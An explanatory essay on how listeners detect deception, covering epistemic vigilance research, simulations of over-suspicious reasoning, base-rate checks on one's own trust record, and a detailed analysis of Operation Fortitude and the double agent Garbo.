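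An apparent motive to lie can prompt suspicion. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports an experiment in which participants judged three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who knew nothing about the background believed all three. Those who learned of a possible motive to lie were less inclined to believe a statement, unless it was of high quality.

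Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) had already argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people constantly monitor what others tell them. They ask how listeners who became watchful only when the situation called for it would notice that it did. They suggest that a listener judges whether to trust the source of a statement while working out what the statement means, usually with little effort. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where a pedestrian trusts the people around her not to bump into her, but keeps track of where they are going and pays more attention if someone behaves oddly.

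Research on children has found that three-year-olds prefer to learn from people who have been right before and who seem well-meaning, and that four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false.

People's low accuracy at detecting lies can't settle the disagreement, because Sperber and colleagues accept that lies are hard to detect from behaviour, and a vigilant listener may be judging the speaker's motives and record instead of his face. The two views differ over how listeners treat a claim before anything has made them suspicious. The most direct evidence on this comes from experiments that test whether people automatically believe what they are told.

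Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. They distracted participants during some of the signals. Distracted participants later tended to remember false statements as true, which suggested that people believe a statement first and reject it only afterwards. But Sperber and colleagues object that nobody had a reason to care what a Monishna was. In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and participants no longer believed them automatically.

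That result counts against the idea that people automatically accept everything they hear. It is weaker evidence for constant vigilance, because the participants had been told to expect false statements, which few people expect in ordinary conversation. The harassment experiment fits both views, since participants who saw no motive to lie may have looked for one and found none.

According to a third theory, listeners use reliable clues when they have them and otherwise guess based on how common honesty is. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compare it with truth-default theory and find that the two describe very different mental processes but often predict the same behaviour.

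The reason most people are honest matters more to a listener deciding how much to check. Sperber and colleagues think people are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, which leaves speakers fewer chances to profit from lying. If so, the listener should keep checking a few statements at random, like the car buyer with her mechanic, even when she rarely finds a lie.

### Reasoning too deeply

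A listener who thinks hard about how she might be deceived can also misjudge people who aren't trying to deceive her. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, simulated this in the 12-round ultimatum game, with the same kinds of proposer as in the anomaly tests. They compared a level-1 receiver, who expects either a random proposer or a haggler, with a level-3 receiver, who expects either a random proposer or a level-2 deceiver who pretends to be random.

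| Proposer | Level-1 receiver | Level-3 receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver pretending to be random | Thinks he is random and accepts low offers | Sees through him and refuses low offers |
| Truly random proposer | Recognises him after about two rounds | Recognises him after about five rounds |
| Haggler | Usually recognises him from his first offer, then refuses until he offers more | Thinks he is random and accepts low offers |

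Deeper reasoning helps the receiver against the deceiver. The level-3 receiver refuses low offers, which makes the deceiver think she is harder to please than she is. The greedier of two simulated deceivers then offers her more, but the other, who was already offering more, changes his offers little.

She takes longer to decide that a truly random proposer isn't deceiving her, because she expects random offers from a deceiver.

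Her mistake with the haggler costs her more. She expects a deceiver to open with 10p to 40p so that he looks random, but a haggler opens with little or nothing. She therefore concludes that he is random and that refusing him would be pointless. She never refuses, so she never discovers that he would have offered more. If he offers 10p every time, she earns £1.20 over the game. If six refusals would have brought him up to 50p, she could have earned as much as £3 from the last six rounds.

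She therefore suspects a trick when a proposer is acting randomly, and mistakes simple bargaining for random behavior. She makes both mistakes because her model doesn't include a proposer who wants something but isn't thinking about her beliefs.

The level-3 receiver was suspicious of ambiguous behaviour only when she thought it was deliberate, so her suspicion also depended on how predictable the players were. When the researchers made everyone's choices much noisier, she took the random proposer for a well-meaning player who made a lot of mistakes.

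These results come from programs, and the level-3 receiver is unusually rigid because she cannot consider that a proposer might be a haggler. Expecting a mixture of levels might avoid the problem, but it takes more computation. To test their idea that deep reasoning can cause excessive suspicion, the researchers propose having people play against programmed proposers of different levels. Alon contrasts this idea with the common assumption that paranoid people are poor at reasoning about other minds. But deep reasoning can't be the only cause. Alon and colleagues note in their later article on anomaly tests that a listener whose tests are too sensitive can also see too much deception, however shallowly she reasons.

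There is some evidence that people's suspicion can be insensitive to motive. In *Paranoid thinking and perceived competitive intention*, participants judged why another player had divided money as he did. Those with higher paranoia scores were more likely to think he meant harm, even when a harmful division would have cost him money.

### Finding the mistakes in her own record

A listener often finds out when she has trusted a liar, but she rarely learns that someone she turned away was honest. Her record will therefore make caution look better than it is unless she checks on some of the speakers she rejected, for example by asking another firm whether a supplier she turned down treated it honestly.

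The buyer should expect that many of the suppliers she refused were honest. If a deceiver costs her 300 and an honest supplier gains her 100, she breaks even when 25 per cent of suppliers are deceivers. She is therefore right to refuse flagged suppliers if 30 per cent of them are deceivers, even though the other 70 per cent are honest. But if only 10 per cent of the suppliers she refused turn out to be deceivers, she is too suspicious.

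Keeping separate records for small and large deals can also show whether she is too trusting. Suppose her record looks like this:

| Size of deal | Deals | Lies | Gain from each honest deal | Loss from each lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 1,960 |
| Large | 10 | 3 | 100 | 500 | −800 |

Overall, she has made a profit and been lied to in only 2.4 per cent of her deals. But she has lost money on the large deals, where speakers lied 30 per cent of the time, above her break-even point of about 17 per cent. Ten large deals are too few to be sure that the true rate of lying is above that point, because if it were exactly at that point, she would still see three or more lies about 22 per cent of the time. She should look at other buyers' large deals before changing her policy, and check the next large offer carefully in the meantime.

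Another sign of excessive suspicion is that she treats every outcome as confirmation. If the supplier delivers late, she concludes that he is cheating her, and if he delivers on time, she concludes that he is winning her trust so that he can cheat her later. Late and on-time delivery can't both be evidence that he is a deceiver. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that he is a deceiver, that a deceiver would give a false delivery date half the time, and that an honest supplier never would. A false date would make her certain that he is a deceiver, so a true one has to lower her estimate, in this case to 18 per cent. A true date may raise the chance that he is a patient liar, even though it lowers the chance that he is a liar at all.

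She can guard against this habit by writing down her estimate before each delivery and what would lower it. If she estimated a 30 per cent chance of a lie on a hundred occasions and found only five lies, she has been too suspicious. If she has refused so many people that she has no outcomes to count, she can accept a few small offers she would normally turn down, choosing amounts she can afford to lose.

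## The tasks applied to Operation Fortitude

Operation Fortitude was the Allied plan to mislead Germany about the time and place of the 1944 invasion of western Europe. The invasion game reduces it to two beaches and one announcement. The real German commanders had to judge hundreds of reports, and British and German records now show how they went wrong.

### An army that did not exist

Allied planners chose Normandy and then set out to keep the Germans watching the Pas-de-Calais, the French coast nearest England. Their main invention was the First US Army Group, supposedly waiting in Kent and Essex under General George Patton. Unseen Histories' *Double Crossing Hitler* explains that the planners assigned it some real divisions, which were training for Normandy, and made up dozens of other units. British and American signallers sent its radio traffic.

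*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) lists the decoys: plywood aircraft and inflatable tanks near Dover, and rubber landing craft in the Thames estuary. Real troops held manoeuvres nearby, and the Allies dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. In a set of slides, Hendricks and McAfee also mention dummy paratroopers that played recorded gunfire.

The Germans also believed they had spies in Britain. Tavares (2001) reports in *Operation Fortitude* that Germany sent 21 agents ahead of its own planned invasion of England. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself. Each new agent had orders to contact one already in place, but those contacts worked for MI5, the British Security Service. The Oxford historian J. C. Masterman, whom MI5 had recruited, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

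A committee decided which true information the double agents could pass on. The British were reading coded German messages, often as fast as the intended recipients, so they could see which stories the Germans believed and change the ones the Germans doubted.

### Garbo's record

The most important double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 code-named Garbo. In 1941 he offered to spy for Britain. The British turned him down, so he persuaded the Germans to hire him. He told them he was in England, but he was in Lisbon, where he used a guidebook and some reference works to invent the 39 reports he sent over nine months. MI5 brought him to London in April 1942, where he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, built up a network of 27 imaginary sub-agents.

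MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how Garbo and MI5 earned German trust. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote that a convoy in Mediterranean camouflage had left the Clyde. The report was true and the letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late to be useful. The Germans replied that they were sorry about the delay and that his last reports were "magnificent".

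Garbo's network sent over 500 radio messages between January 1944 and the Normandy landings on 6 June. MI5 arranged for him to send an urgent warning at three o'clock that morning, too late to make any military difference. The German operator missed the appointment, so Garbo could complain about negligence, and his reputation rose again.

On 9 June Garbo sent the message that all this had prepared for. He reported that Patton's army group had not moved, and concluded that Normandy was a diversion to help the coming assault on the Pas-de-Calais. According to Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), on 8 June the German High Command had authorised the 1st SS Panzer Division and the Fifteenth Army to move to Normandy. Garbo's report reached Hitler, and the Germans halted the move.

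Hendricks and McAfee say that 19 German divisions stayed at the Pas-de-Calais after the landing, and that the ruse lasted several critical days. MI5 counts 19 infantry and two armoured divisions there throughout July and August. In late July the Germans told Garbo he had won the Iron Cross.

The timing suggests that his message mattered. But most German commanders had expected the main landing at the Pas-de-Calais all along, so nobody can say how many of those divisions would have moved without the message.

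### Who gained if the Germans believed him

Garbo posed as a fanatical Nazi. A real Nazi would have gained by informing the Germans accurately, while a British agent would have gained most by misleading them about the invasion. The Germans therefore couldn't use his apparent motive to judge his reports until they knew who controlled him, and their only evidence of that motive was what he said about himself.

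The Germans had a way of testing some agents. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* describes a double agent, code-named Treasure, who had a secret control signal. By adding a letter or making a small error, she could have told the Germans that she was sending under duress. Her British handlers feared she would send the signal but took the risk, and she never sent it. Such a signal protects the listener only while the agent wants to use it. It was useless against Garbo, who had wanted to deceive the Germans from the start.

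The size of Garbo's network should also have worried the Germans. If ten independent agents each send a report that is twice as likely if Calais is the target as if it is not, together the reports multiply the odds on Calais by 1,024. If one man writes all ten, they multiply the odds by only about two, as a single report would. If he works for the enemy, they may be no evidence at all. The Germans could not know that the sub-agents were imaginary, but they knew that almost everything reached them through Garbo.

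Some of the exaggeration of Allied strength came from the Germans themselves. According to Warfare History Network, Colonel von Roenne, the head of the intelligence office that studied the western armies, submitted an inflated count of 89 Allied divisions. Other Germans accepted the figure because it came from him, and it made Patton's army group more believable.

### What level of reasoning the Germans assumed

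*German Defense Measures, 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, shows that the German commanders spent months looking for Allied tricks. In January the High Command wondered whether the noisy preparations for a second front were hiding a main attack elsewhere, perhaps in the Balkans. After the Allies landed at Anzio in Italy that month and paused on the beaches, General Jodl decided that they were trying to draw German reserves away. He told Hitler to expect more attacks around the edges of Europe before the real one across the Channel.

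A commander who reasons this way will suspect that the first landing is a feint. Garbo's message of 9 June reinforced that suspicion. The Germans thus doubted the real landing they could see in Normandy and trusted an informant who was lying to them. Crawford leaves open whether they believed the fake army was real or expected a double bluff and inverted the message one time too many.

The British could read the German reaction to each story, so they didn't have to guess how many steps the Germans reasoned. They could stay one step ahead even if the Germans became more suspicious.

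### What the late warnings should have told them

Garbo's handlers were planning much further ahead than the Germans allowed for. Tavares quotes the British aim of keeping agents ready for a large deception at the critical moment. The invasion was that moment, since no later chance to lie was likely to be worth as much.

The Germans treated each true report from Garbo as a reason to trust him. They should have asked whether any of his reports had ever helped them. Suppose a German officer initially believes there is a one-in-five chance that Garbo is under British control. He thinks a genuine spy would get a warning through in time for half of all major operations, while a controlled one never would. The chance of British control then rises to one in three after the late letter about North Africa, and to one in two after the late warning about Normandy.

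Garbo had fixed the call for three in the morning on the day of the invasion, too late for any division to reach the beaches. The Germans excused the second delay because their own operator had missed the call. An officer who recorded when each warning was due, instead of when it arrived, would have noticed by 9 June that this one would have been too late even if the operator had answered.

### Clues they had, and clues only we have

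| Clue | Could the Germans have used it then? |
|---|---|
| Garbo reported a Liverpool–Malta convoy that didn't exist | Yes. U-boat Command prepared to intercept it and could have asked why it never came |
| He wrote that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine | Yes, if anyone who knew Glasgow had read the report |
| Air photographs showed no activity in the ports of south-east England | Yes. Admiral Krancke, the naval commander in the west, noted this on 26 April |
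| Heavy bombing had spared Cherbourg and Le Havre, alone among the major French ports | Yes. Krancke's command noticed it in May |
| The British controlled all the agents | Only as a suspicion, because new agents had contacted old ones and one traitor could betray the rest |
| The British were reading German codes | No, this is hindsight |

British codebreakers saw Garbo's early reports in German radio traffic before they knew who he was, and the number of false claims puzzled them. A reader who checked the reports against facts about Britain could therefore have spotted the errors at the time. The Germans had the same reports and trusted him more and more.

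The clues from the Channel were less decisive than they look now. Allied aircraft made German reconnaissance flights difficult, so a few photographs of empty ports were weak evidence. Krancke concluded in April that the coast north-east of Cap Gris Nez was safe, yet in early June he expected any large landing at the Pas-de-Calais. On 4 June he thought the Allied preparations might be partly a hoax.

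Hitler guessed in March that the Allies would land in Normandy or Brittany, and in May he had the Cotentin peninsula in western Normandy reinforced. The records don't show how he reached the guess, and many other German guesses that spring were wrong, so it is hard to count his as good analysis.

### What a safe division of forces would have looked like

Unlike the defender in the invasion game, the Germans could divide their forces. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in that game, and the loss at each place falls in proportion to the share of the mobile reserve near it. The safe mix then becomes a division of the reserve, with 60 per cent near Calais and 40 per cent near Normandy.

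On the eve of the invasion the Germans had seven armoured or motorised divisions in the north that they could have used this way. The safe split would have been about four near Calais and three near Normandy. In fact, one was at Caen, in Normandy, and three more were within marching distance of the Norman coast. Two were in position to reinforce the army at the Pas-de-Calais, and the seventh was on the Belgian–Dutch border. By this rough measure, Fortitude had not pulled too much armour away from Normandy before the landing.

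The seven divisions were hard to move. Field Marshal Rommel controlled three of them and the High Command kept the other four, so Field Marshal Rundstedt, the commander in the west, could not send any of them himself. Allied aircraft would also attack anything that moved by road or rail. According to the official history, this inability to manoeuvre was the critical German weakness. Judging Garbo more accurately would not have fixed it.

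The most damaging mistake that better judgment could have prevented came after 6 June. Suppose keeping a division at Calais does 1 unit of harm if no second landing comes, and moving it does 1.5 units if one does. The commander should keep it there while the chance of a second landing is above 40 per cent. If he puts that chance at 70 per cent on 9 June, he is right to wait, even with some doubts about Garbo.

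Each day without a second landing should lower the German commander's estimate that one is coming. If the landing was equally likely on any day of the next four weeks, the chance that it is still coming falls to 54 per cent after two weeks and 37 per cent after three, so he should start moving divisions around the end of June. Weapons and Warfare recounts that on 24 July British intelligence still saw "no considerable transfer" of forces from the Pas-de-Calais. MI5 says that Rundstedt overruled Rommel's proposal to move the divisions to Normandy. A commander who expected a longer delay could reasonably have waited longer, but he needed to decide in advance how many days without a landing would change his mind.

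### Feints as noisy signals

Hendricks and McAfee offer an explanation that doesn't assume the Germans were gullible. In their model, an attacker divides his force between two places, one of which matters more to him. The defender receives a report naming one of the places, and the more force the attacker sends to a place, the more likely the report is to name it. The defender then divides his own force. A feint is the force the attacker sends to the place that matters less to him.

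The result depends on how sharply the reports respond to the attacker's choice. Suppose he sends 70 per cent of his force to Normandy. Hendricks and McAfee call the reports noisy if they name Normandy more than half but less than 70 per cent of the time, and revealing if they do so more than 70 per cent of the time. With noisy reports, the attacker always makes a small feint and sends most of his force to the real target. With revealing reports, a small feint does not fool the defender, so the attacker randomises between attacking with his whole force and putting more than half of it into the feint.

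The table gives the extreme cases when only one place matters. The attacker's advantage is his share of force at the target minus the defender's share there.

| Reports | Attacker's plan | Attacker's force at target | Defender's force at target | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost pure noise | Tiny feint | Nearly 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Almost perfectly revealing | No feint | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Almost perfectly revealing | Large feint | Just under 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

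The attacker has no advantage on the borderline between noisy and revealing reports. Once reports are revealing, making them clearer can therefore help him, because a false trail is then easier to lay.

Hendricks and McAfee place Normandy among the noisy cases, in which the defender should split his force almost equally and lean slightly towards the place the reports name. This matches the placement of the German armour fairly well before 6 June but badly in the following weeks. The model has only one attack and ends when it comes, whereas Fortitude did its greatest damage by persuading the Germans that a second attack was coming.

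Crawford treats the fake army as approximately cheap talk, whereas in their model a false report requires the attacker to divert real force from the place he wants to win. The bombing of Calais fits their model somewhat, since it diverted Allied force in a similar way. But Crawford's description fits the double agents better, because Garbo's messages required almost no resources and he could write them wherever the troops were.

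In Crawford's model, the Allies also have a reason to feint at Calais rather than Normandy. In the military version of Hendricks and McAfee's model, the attacker picks his target at random, so the feint could have been at either place. But Crawford admits that the actual history was much more complex. The planners chose Normandy before they designed the deception, and the Germans had already given the Calais coast priority for troops and concrete, so it was easier to confirm their expectation of an attack there than to reverse it.

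*Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator that approaches its prey under the ordinary sounds of a forest. In a safe forest, each noise is independent of the last, but when a predator is adding to the noise, a streak becomes more likely to continue the longer it has lasted. MI5 designed its agents' scraps of information to support the same conclusion, so a German analyst might have looked for a similar pattern in them. But honest reports about a real army at Dover would also have agreed with one another, so a streak alone could not have shown whether the agents were lying.

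### The analysts' checklist

Intelligence analysts have their own questions for detecting deception, set out in Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson's handbook of analytic techniques. Analysts ask whether the opponent has the motive, opportunity and means to deceive, and whether he has done so before. They also ask whether he could control the sources, and how well each piece of evidence agrees with the rest.

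In wartime the enemy always has a motive to deceive, so asking about motive cannot separate a true report from a false one. In June 1944 the question could even have done harm, because a German who concluded that the Allies were probably attempting a deception could easily have taken the Normandy landing for it. He also needed to ask who claimed that Normandy was the trick, through whom the report came, and whether that person's warnings had ever arrived in time. The questions about sources and evidence would have led him to the late warnings, the missing convoy and the quiet ports.

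Applying the checklist to Fortitude is not good evidence that it works, since anyone doing so today already knows it was a deception. A fair test would also include honest sources and count how many the checklist wrongly flagged as deceptive, but direct tests of this kind are scarce.

In a related method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists rival explanations and checks every piece of evidence against each. In a study published in 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the method with intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in it. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probability estimates were slightly less accurate than those of the untrained analysts. Combining several analysts' estimates improved accuracy substantially.
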